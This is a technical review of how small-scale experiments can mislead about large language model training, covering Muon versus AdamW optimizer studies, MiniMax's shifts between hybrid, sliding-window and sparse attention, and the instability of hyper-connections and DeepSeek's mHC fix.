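Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and got yet another ranking. At 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW that don't use matrix structure. SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

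Batch size accounts for part of the disagreement. A gradient averaged over less text is noisier, and some optimizers handle noise better than others. In 124-million-parameter models trained on the same total amount of text, Semenov and colleagues found that MARS and several other optimizers did much better with batches of 131,000 tokens than with 16,000. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 tokens per batch. They argue that small batches favor optimizers designed to average out noise, while larger ones favor Muon. Semenov and colleagues used batch sizes closer to Wen's for their 720-million-parameter models, but their learning rates were 0.001 to 0.002, well below the 0.004 to 0.008 that Wen and colleagues found best at 520 million.

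Semenov and colleagues also tried to reproduce SOAP's advantage over AdamW at 583 million parameters, and found that it depended on the shared training settings. The original runs ended with a relatively high learning rate, used very little weight decay and added an extra penalty to the loss. When the researchers changed these settings, AdamW outperformed SOAP.

They found that the original version of Muon, which did not apply weight decay to the matrices that Muon updates, did worse as models grew. A version with weight decay everywhere was much better at all three sizes they tried. A lab that had tested only the original might have concluded that Muon itself didn't scale.

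### Muon in very large models

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI identified two changes needed to use Muon at scale, which were adding weight decay and adjusting the size of Muon's updates. With both changes, Moonshot found that Muon matched AdamW's performance using about 52% of the training compute, making it about 1.9 times as efficient. It then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Wen and colleagues question such a large gain because Moonshot had not tuned the two optimizers' settings separately.

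Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and added QK-Clip to keep attention scores from growing too large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The run showed that Muon could train a model of that size, but measuring how much compute it saved would have required a matching run with AdamW.

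Other Chinese developers followed. PyTorch lists GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, among the models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the network because the model learned faster and training was more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further improvement from applying Muon to each attention head separately. These companies could have kept AdamW, so their adoption of Muon is decent evidence that it helps, but it doesn't show how much.

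Most of these developers choose Muon's settings by a simpler method than μP. In a square matrix of width $d$, the entries of a Muon update have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The developers rescale them to about the size of AdamW's updates, then reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the target size as 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. Qiu and colleagues consider this the wrong way to carry settings across widths. If AdamW's learning rate falls as $1/\text{width}$, the method makes Muon's effective learning rate fall as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, although under μP it should stay constant. Large models may therefore not be getting Muon's full benefit.

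The most informative large comparison so far comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) used this rescaling method to train two mixture-of-experts models with each optimizer. One model had 30 billion parameters, used 3 billion per token and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, used 8 billion per token and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about $5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, a few hundred times as much as the largest runs by Qiu and colleagues. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

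| Benchmarks | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with doubled batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon matched or beat AdamW everywhere except in mathematics at the larger size, and it reached a lower training loss. It also worked with much larger batches, which let a developer spread training over more chips and finish sooner. The comparison at 72 billion parameters is less controlled because only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually.

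These results make it less likely that Muon's advantage disappears in large models, but they don't directly test the prediction for 7 billion parameters, which was for a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA's smaller model was trained on 1,000 tokens for each parameter it used per token, and Wen and colleagues had themselves found that the gain from matrix-based optimizers grows with more data.

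An optimizer can do badly at scale because of how it is implemented, as NVIDIA found with SOAP. To save time, the standard code updated SOAP's rotation only about every ten steps and left out the latest gradient. With large batches, this caused oscillations that died down in a 621-million-parameter model but left an 8-billion-parameter model much worse than one trained with AdamW. When Khona and colleagues updated the rotation at every step and included the latest gradient, SOAP did about as well as Muon. The oscillations were visible in the small model, but someone who looked only at its final loss could have missed them.

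### How the dispute stands

The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters was fragile. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer gives unstable constants. When they refitted AdamW's law leaving out one run at a time, one constant came out as 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. They propose using AdamW's exponents for every optimizer and fitting only two factors for each, one for its parameter efficiency and one for its data efficiency. This more than halved the error when they predicted the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from smaller ones.

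However, their law can't show whether Muon's gain shrinks with size, because each factor in it is fixed across sizes. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) tests this better by fitting a separate exponent to each optimizer. The exponents were nearly identical, at about 0.05, so the gain was nearly constant over the range tested.

| Study | Muon's gain over AdamW | Trend with size |
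|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | about 1.9 | steady |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.4 falling to 1.1 | falls |
| Qiu and colleagues | about 1.4 | steady |
| Volkova and colleagues | 1.4 or 2.1 in data, depending on the model family | steady by assumption |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | 1.55 | steady |

Most of the evidence now suggests that the gain persists as models grow, probably at a factor of around 1.4 to 1.6 in tokens or compute. How much of it remains at the frontier is still uncertain, because none of the large runs measured a compute-equivalent gain.

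The two groups that disagreed most clearly had trained models of the same sizes, so larger runs alone would not have resolved the dispute. Larger runs with the same poor settings would have strengthened the wrong conclusion. A gain can vanish with size because the comparison is flawed, not because of the idea itself. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) gives an example with a variant of Muon that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. With a rule that lowered the learning rate for deeper models and longer runs, the variant's gain over ordinary Muon rose from about 1 in the smallest model to 1.58 at $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. Under that rule, the largest model needed a learning rate about 4.4 times lower than the smallest. With one learning rate for every size, the gain fell to 0.70.

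The same argument could excuse any idea that fails at scale, since its supporters can always say better tuning would have saved it. The argument is convincing only if they tune the baseline as carefully. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a new weight-decay schedule for Muon and found that comparisons with an untuned baseline overstated its benefit about tenfold. The overstated benefit shrank in larger models, while the small benefit that remained after tuning increased with size. That trend comes from only three model sizes, the largest using 15 million parameters per token, but it is another case in which tuning reversed the apparent effect of scale.

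Developers can check settings as Qiu and colleagues did, by doubling and halving them in the largest models they can train several times. Each such run at 1.4 billion parameters takes about $2.4\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. At frontier scale, developers can't repeat runs this way and have to rely on the transfer rule.

### Fewer tokens, less time and better models

A gain in tokens isn't always a gain in time, because Muon's matrix multiplications take work of their own. For a square matrix of width $d$, each round of multiplication takes about $6d^3$ FLOPs, while training the matrix on a batch of $B$ tokens takes about $6d^2B$. With $k$ rounds, the extra work as a share of training is

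$$\frac{6kd^3}{6d^2B}=\frac{kd}{B}.$$

With 5 rounds, a width of 512 and a batch of 16,000 tokens, the calculated overhead is 16%. NVIDIA used 16 rounds, but with a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, the calculated overhead is only about 0.3%. The real overhead can be much larger if several chips repeat the calculation or have to exchange whole matrices.

Small tests can therefore make Muon look too slow. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Volkova and colleagues also found that Muon had almost no advantage in running time, although it still made better use of the model's parameters. The problem doesn't always go away in larger models. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion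 Transformers* (2026), which covers image-generating networks with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon kept its advantage per step at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. Engineers can reduce such delays with better code, so these delays are a weaker reason to reject an optimizer than a higher loss.

A more serious doubt is whether lower pretraining loss leads to a better finished model. After pretraining, developers normally fine-tune a model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*) found that Muon's advantage after fine-tuning became a disadvantage once pretraining used enough data. In larger models the reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. If this also holds at frontier scale, where developers train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio,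 Muon could keep its lead in pretraining loss and still produce a worse model after fine-tuning. A small study that stopped at the Chinchilla ratio and measured only pretraining loss would not reveal this.

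## Hybrid attention at MiniMax, a weakness that small-model benchmarks missed

A test that measures only pretraining loss can also miss a weakness in the architecture. In January 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a very large model in which most of the attention layers used a variant that needs less compute. Small models with this design had matched ordinary transformers on standard benchmarks. In October 2025 MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model, partly because the larger model had proved worse at reasoning that links several facts.

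### Cheaper kinds of attention

In full attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the compute. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attention compute for one layer as $2hdN^2$ FLOPs, for $N$ tokens and $h$ heads of dimension $d$. The paper's test model has 41 layers, each with 64 heads of dimension 128, and uses 6 billion parameters per token. For the last token of an 8,000-token passage, attention takes about 11 billion FLOPs and the rest of the model about 12 billion. For the last token of a million-token passage, attention takes about 1.3 trillion.

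Full attention passes each match between a query and a key through an exponential function, so the model has to keep every key. Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The model can then add each token's key and value to a running matrix $S$ and read from that matrix with the current query:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad o_t^\top=q_t^\top S_t$$

The matrix never grows, so the work per token stays constant. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that linear attention is equivalent to a recurrent network, a type of model that includes the LSTM. With heads of dimension 128, each matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Lookups become less exact in long passages because at most 128 keys of that dimension can be perpendicular to one another. The output is $\sum_i (q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$, so when keys overlap, a query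 for one token also retrieves small amounts of other tokens' values. In full attention, the exponential suppresses these weak matches.

Sliding-window attention keeps the exponential but lets each token attend only to the most recent few hundred or few thousand tokens. A hybrid combines either of these kinds of attention, which need less compute, with some layers of full attention, which can attend to the whole passage.

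### What the small hybrids showed

*MiniMax-01* (2025) compares full attention, linear attention alone, and a hybrid with full attention in one of every eight layers. Each design was trained at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on passages of 8,192 tokens. The hybrid had a lower loss than full attention at equal compute, but its loss fell slightly more slowly as compute grew, with a scaling exponent of 0.0763 compared with 0.0798. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore narrowed the gap by about 0.8% of the loss.

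That trend may be weak evidence of how well hybrids learn. By MiniMax's FLOP formulas, the hybrid needs about 62% less compute per token than full attention at a network width of 512, but only about 21% less at 4,096, because attention takes a smaller share of the compute in wider networks. At a fixed passage length, the hybrid's lead would therefore shrink even if it learned equally well from every token. MiniMax also used the same learning rate for every model size and never lowered it, which makes the slopes unreliable.

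The small runs did reveal one weakness in the purely linear models. They did about as well as full attention on most tasks but badly on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text, so MiniMax rejected them. The hybrid passed, scoring 95.7 at one billion parameters, while hybrids that used sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens scored between 26 and 54.

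MiniMax then trained two mixture-of-experts models on a trillion tokens each. Each model had 28 billion parameters, with 5 billion active per token, and took about $3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs to train, so the test was small only by frontier standards. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks. For example, it scored 49.5 against 49.3 on MMLU, which uses exam questions, and 6.8 against 4.6 on MATH, which uses competition problems.

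In the same paper, a stabilized form of post-norm called DeepNorm beat pre-norm in 48-layer models that use 9.3 billion parameters per token. It did better on seven of eight benchmarks, scoring 50.2 against 43.9 on MMLU. This goes against the small-scale evidence from Lourie and colleagues, who found pre-norm better in models of up to 134 million parameters but did not test DeepNorm.

MiniMax-Text-01 used the hybrid design at full scale. It had 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token, and only 10 of its 80 layers used full attention.

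### The return to full attention

*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) explains why MiniMax changed its mind about hybrid attention. The company's small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, MATH, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and LongBench (a test on long passages). A larger hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks". A multi-hop question needs several lookups in sequence, such as finding who signed a contract and then which company that person works for.

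MiniMax developed proxy metrics, cheaper tests meant to predict this ability, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But it didn't know whether the metrics would still track real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on M2, calls the correlation between the metrics and real performance fragile.

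These accounts are credible because MiniMax had good reason to want the hybrid to work, but neither gives scores for the multi-hop deficit or compares Text-01 with a full-attention model of the same size and training data. MiniMax also had practical reasons to switch. Software for linear attention was less mature, and the method was more sensitive to rounding errors. It also did not yet work well with reusing stored results for repeated prompts or drafting several tokens at once, two common ways to speed up a deployed model.

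### A sliding-window hybrid at M2's scale

The M2 report does give figures for a different hybrid, which used sliding-window attention instead of linear attention. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them per token. The first eight rows below come from tests after pretraining, and the last four come from agent tasks after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
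|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Finding several hidden facts, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translating from a rare language described in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
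| Customer service, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Search tasks (XBench) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

Someone who tested the hybrid only on MMLU, MATH and retrieval at 32,000 tokens would have had no reason to reject it. It did worse than full attention at 128,000 tokens and in translation. The evidence from agent tasks is mixed, with full attention ahead on five of the seven that MiniMax reports.

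All of these comparisons use one model size, so they show an effect of passage length, not model size. A developer who tests only on short passages could miss this weakness in a model of any size.

The hybrid was also converted from a model already trained with full attention. MiniMax put sliding windows on some of the attention and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. According to its analysis, the heads that look things up across a passage form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly move them. Putting a window on such a head cuts off an ability the head has already learned. A hybrid trained from the start could learn to put its long-range lookups in the full-attention layers, so these results are weak evidence against hybrids trained that way. MiniMax recommended studying GPT-OSS and Gemma, two families of open models that use sliding windows.

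### Sparse attention in M3 and M4

MiniMax gave up full attention again with M3, a model of about 428 billion parameters released in June 2026. M3 uses sparse attention. In each layer, a small extra set of queries and keys scores the whole passage in blocks of 128 tokens. The model picks the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, and applies exact attention to those 2,048 tokens. Unlike a sliding window, this method can reach any token in the passage. The scoring step still grows with the square of the passage length, but in the test model of Lai and colleagues it takes about a thirty-second as much compute as full attention.

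MiniMax reported that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities". It compared three models, each with 109 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched to it after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
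| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER (retrieval), 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After further training on long passages, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. On the part of RULER closest to multi-hop reasoning, which requires following a chain of variable assignments, the converted model scored 96.8 and the full-attention model 97.8. Conversion evidently does not have to ruin long-range retrieval if the model can still access every token. However, Lai and colleagues list a gap in long-context retrieval as an unsolved problem, and on one group of document-search tasks the converted model scored 32.5, compared with 34.6 for the full-attention model.

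MiniMax says its later model M4 uses a second version of sparse attention, combined with multi-query attention, in all 68 attention layers. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them per token. *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (TechNode, 2026) reported its launch on December 4. *Flash-MSA* (Nanduru, 2026) notes that several other open models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2, also use sparse attention.

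### Developers who kept linear attention

Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion about linear hybrids. *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a model that combines linear and full attention and uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters per token. It outscored a full-attention version trained with the same recipe, by 51.0 to 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and by 84.3 to 81.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

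Moonshot then scaled the design up in Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the model essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Alibaba's Qwen team chose a linear hybrid for Qwen3-Next, and Lai and colleagues also count the team's later Qwen3.5 among the hybrids. Dborin, in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, points out that the latest Qwen and Kimi families use related forms of linear attention.

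These models make it unlikely that linear hybrids in general fail at scale, so the deficits in Text-01 may have come from its particular design. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the linear layers in Moonshot's K3 control when each value in their memory is overwritten, and they make up three of every four attention layers. Text-01 used an older form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers. However, K3 is not a controlled test of the design at 2.8 trillion parameters, because nobody has trained a full-attention version for comparison.

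### Whether the runs or the measurements failed

The measurements were clearly inadequate. MMLU mostly tests knowledge and uses short passages, and the needle test requires only one lookup, which a few full-attention layers can handle. Loss is also a poor way to detect rare failures because it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a distant fact, and a hybrid gives that token a probability of 10% where full attention gives it 90%. The average loss rises by only 0.0022, about 0.1% of a typical loss, although the hybrid has lost most of the ability to recall distant facts.

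Benchmarks of final answers have a different problem in small models, which is that a model cannot visibly lose an ability it barely has. Suppose a question needs four correct steps, and a hybrid is five percentage points less accurate than full attention at each one:

| | Accuracy per step | Questions answered correctly | Questions needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 50% against 45% | 6.3% against 4.1% | about 850 |
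| Large models | 95% against 90% | 81% against 66% | about 60 |

The last column gives the number of questions at which the gap equals two standard errors, if each model's answers vary independently. The weakness is the same size in both rows, but it is much harder to detect in the small models. Scores of 4.6 and 6.8 on MATH were already so low that a deficit in multi-step reasoning could lower them only a little. The numbers in the table are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a defect can seem to emerge with scale when it has only become easier to detect.

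A better small-scale evaluation would vary the number of lookups and the length of the passage separately, and train the small models on the task until they scored well above zero. It could also measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which changes before the model starts answering correctly. Lai and colleagues did something similar with pilot models that used 1.5 billion parameters per token. A sliding-window model had higher perplexity on text from agent tasks than a sparse-attention model throughout training, although both attended to the same number of tokens. Small runs with this measurement therefore showed signs of a weakness in sliding windows that MMLU had missed in a model as large as M2.

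It is unknown whether such a test would have caught the multi-hop deficit in Text-01. MiniMax designed its proxy metrics after the deficit had appeared, when it knew what to look for. Some defects may also depend on model size, such as the numerical-precision problems that MiniMax encountered only during reinforcement learning on M1, the successor to Text-01.

Testing directly on difficult tasks avoids the need for a proxy, but MiniMax writes that the experiment compute needed for a statistically significant signal "grows astronomically" as tasks get harder. Small models fail nearly every hard task, so the developer has to train larger ones, and each attempt at an agent task can involve hundreds of steps. Even then, the results may be unclear. On GAIA-103, a set of 103 assistant tasks, full attention scored 53.4 and M2's sliding-window hybrid 51.5, a difference of two tasks. Detecting a real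 two-point gap between scores near 50% would take about 5,000 independent tasks per model.

A proxy that takes little compute can replace some of that testing, but only after a developer has checked it on pairs of large models whose difference is already known, such as M2 and its sliding-window hybrid. A proxy that gave those two models equal scores would be useless for choosing how a model should handle long passages.

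## Hyper-connections and instability that appears in large models

MiniMax's large hybrid trained normally but was worse at one kind of reasoning. A new design can also make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss that waste compute or ruin the run. In December 2025, DeepSeek described this problem in hyper-connections, a new way of passing information between layers. Earlier models with hyper-connections had learned faster and trained more smoothly than ordinary ones.

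### From one stream to several

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer's computation (attention or a feed-forward network). Engineers call the addition a residual connection and the running sum the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so an early layer's output reaches the end of the network intact. Gradients can travel back just as directly, which makes very deep networks trainable.

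Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream with several, usually four. If $X_l$ has one row per stream, the update is

$$X_{l+1}=H_lX_l+w_l\,F_l(r_l^{\top}X_l).$$

The reading weights $r_l$ combine the streams into one input for the layer, and the writing weights $w_l$ set how much of its output goes to each stream. The mixing matrix $H_l$ moves information between streams. The model learns all three, and they can vary from token to token. The layer's computation is unchanged, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs less than 0.2% more FLOPs per token.

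A ByteDance team trained each of its models on 500 billion tokens. Hyper-connections with four streams lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 at 1 billion parameters and from 2.581 to 2.559 at 7 billion. With hyper-connections, a mixture-of-experts model that used 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline. The loss of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model spiked often during training, while the version with hyper-connections had no spikes.

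### Why repeated mixing is risky

A residual connection passes a signal from layer to layer unchanged, while hyper-connections multiply it by another mixing matrix at every layer. Suppose there are four streams, and each matrix keeps every stream and adds a thirtieth of each of the other three. If all four streams carry the same signal, one mixing step makes it $1+3/30=1.1$ times as large, and 60 steps make it $1.1^{60}$, or about 300, times as large.

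The table shows the total gain at the depths of three DeepSeek models. Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, so a model with 30 blocks mixes its streams 60 times.

| Model size | Mixing steps | Total at 0.9 per step | Total at 1.05 per step | Total at 1.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 24 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 9 billion | 36 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 31 |
| 27 billion | 60 | 0.002 | 19 | 304 |

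Gradients pass back through the same matrices, so they can explode or vanish in the same way. Real matrices differ between layers and tokens, and their effects may partly cancel, so this calculation shows only what could happen.

### DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter models

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that training large models with hyper-connections can become unstable. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 27 billion parameters, about 4.1 billion of them active per token, on 262 billion tokens. Around step 12,000 of 50,000, the loss of the model with plain hyper-connections surged and its gradients became erratic.

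To measure the amplification, the team multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers together, then summed the absolute values in each row of the product for forward signals and in each column for backward gradients. The largest sum is the worst-case gain, which is 1 for an ordinary residual connection. In the unstable model it peaked at about 3,000. A gain of only 14% per step, compounded over 60 steps, would produce that.

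DeepSeek's fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth.

A procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp produces these matrices. It makes all entries positive with an exponential function, then alternately divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. For example, one round turns

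$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.57&0.43\\0.40&0.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows now sum to 1 and the columns to 0.97 and 1.03. More rounds bring the column sums closer to 1. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, which leaves small errors. The worst-case gain in its 27-billion-parameter model reached about 1.6. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time.

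The final loss with mHC was 0.021 below that of the ordinary baseline. If the baseline's loss was around 2, that is about 1%, equivalent to a compute saving of roughly a fifth at an exponent of 0.05. The unstable model also did well on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Plain hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
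| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Average of all eight tests | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Plain hyper-connections beat the baseline on all eight tests, with about four-fifths of mHC's average gain. The earlier results therefore predicted the benefit but not the instability. A developer would still have good reason to avoid the plain version in a much longer run, because the model might not recover from another surge.

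Xie and colleagues also compared mHC with the baseline at 3 and 9 billion parameters. mHC's advantage shrank only slightly over a 45-fold range of compute. They did not publish the same comparison for plain hyper-connections, so their results don't show at what size the instability begins.

### Whether a smaller run could have shown the problem

Training compute and depth alone don't explain the instability. ByteDance's stable 7-billion-parameter model took about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs to train, three times as many as DeepSeek's unstable one. Its parameter counts also imply 32 blocks, two more than DeepSeek's model had. The two models differ in architecture, data and settings, and any of these differences could have contributed.

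The instability can also appear in a much smaller model. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained a 28-block model with 0.75 billion parameters on about 15 billion tokens. With plain hyper-connections its gradients exploded, while mHC and three other constrained versions stayed stable. Each run used about $7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, roughly a hundredth of the compute for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model. The small model was nearly as deep as DeepSeek's, which may be why it showed the problem. Shrinking a model by removing layers also removes most of the repeated multiplication.

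Liu and colleagues already knew what to look for. But the risk follows from the update formula, and gradient sizes and the product of the mixing matrices are easy to record in any run. ByteDance's smooth loss curves were good evidence about those particular models but weaker evidence about the design, because a loss curve can stay smooth while the total gain grows.

### Raising the learning rate to imitate scale

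A developer who doesn't know which measurement to watch could try to provoke instability on purpose. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the learning rate of small models and so reproduced two instabilities that other teams had seen in large ones.

In one of these faults, the scores that compare queries with keys grow until each token attends almost entirely to one other token. This had disrupted the training of a 22-billion-parameter image model. Without a fix, training failed at lower learning rates in larger models, so a small model trained at a high learning rate could reproduce the fault that a large model shows at a moderate one. The large model's fix, normalizing queries and keys before comparing them, also worked in the small models. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at a learning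 rate of 0.3.

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to show how the largest attention score changed with model size. Every run in which that score passed 10,000 had failed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000. They trained the model, and it failed with a score close to the prediction. A developer could track the total gain of the mixing matrices across model sizes in the same way.

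The same approach revealed a poorly documented problem. In larger models, gradients shrank to about the size of $\epsilon$, the constant that prevents division by zero in AdamW, so the updates became too small. Lowering $\epsilon$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a very high learning rate.

The analogy with scale has limits. Making models deeper increased their sensitivity to the learning rate faster than making them wider, so a shallow test model may look more robust than a deeper one would be. The study covered gradual failures, not sudden loss spikes. μP kept the best learning rate steady across widths but did not make the models less sensitive to a bad one.

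The Qwen team now uses such tests to vet new designs, requiring each to be at least as stable as its predecessor under the same stress. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Qwen's previous design spiked frequently at four times the best learning rate, while the new one did not. The new design then had no loss spikes in the full training run of a 125-billion-parameter model. That is encouraging, but Qwen had already trained a 397-billion-parameter flagship with the previous design, so spikes under stress evidently don't mean that a design is unusable at normal settings.

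### A harsher test of the repaired designs

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most demanding stress test of hyper-connections so far, which combined 64 blocks, 512 experts per mixture-of-experts layer and ten times the usual learning rate. The paper compares mHC with two designs that keep several streams but never mix them. IdentityHC replaces the mixing matrix with the identity matrix. SimpleHC does the same and also computes the reading and writing weights for four layers at a time, which saves training time.

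| Design | Mixing | Loss in normal training, 15 billion parameters | Stress test, 230 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | none | 1.678 | not included |
| Plain hyper-connections | unconstrained | 1.660 | not included |
| mHC | doubly stochastic | 1.659 | severe spikes |
| identityHC | none | 1.660 | stable |
| SimpleHC | none | 1.660 | stable |

Under stress, the size of mHC's gradient reached about 1.9 million, and its loss spiked too. In one early layer that the team examined, the trouble began in the feed-forward network, not the mixing. The network turned inputs of typical size 0.3 into outputs of about 23,000. But mixing could make such outliers worse, because 20 rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp were not always enough to make every row and column sum to 1. One matrix still had row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and it increased the signal by 38%. Liu and colleagues had seen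 milder errors under normal conditions, with column sums as high as 2 in single layers and 3.6 across the whole network.

The test therefore showed that mHC's guarantee can fail in practice, and that models without mixing can survive conditions in which mHC doesn't. It can't show whether the depth, the number of experts or the learning rate caused the failure, because Zhang and colleagues changed all three together. It also doesn't show that mHC will fail in an ordinary large run. DeepSeek used mHC in *DeepSeek-V4*, where it also limited the feed-forward outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these limits may help by removing outliers before they enter the streams.

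The test also took a lot of compute. The models used 6 billion parameters per token and trained for 28,000 steps. If the batches were as large as in the team's 30-billion-parameter runs, each stress run took about $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, nearly as much as DeepSeek's original 27-billion-parameter run. A smaller version would be more useful for screening, but researchers would first have to check that it ranks designs in the same order as the full-size test.

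### Whether the mixing was necessary

A different small experiment might have made most of these tests unnecessary. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues added the three learned parts one after another. Mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the reading and writing weights brought the total reduction to 0.027. They concluded that mixing was the most valuable part and worked on making it stable.

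In Zhang and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models, unconstrained mixing with fixed reading and writing weights lowered the loss by 0.018, and so did learned reading and writing weights with no mixing. Combining unconstrained mixing with learned weights lowered it by 0.021. Either change alone seems to provide most of the gain, so whichever one a researcher adds first will look essential. At 30 billion parameters, mHC and the two designs without mixing all reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary residual connection.

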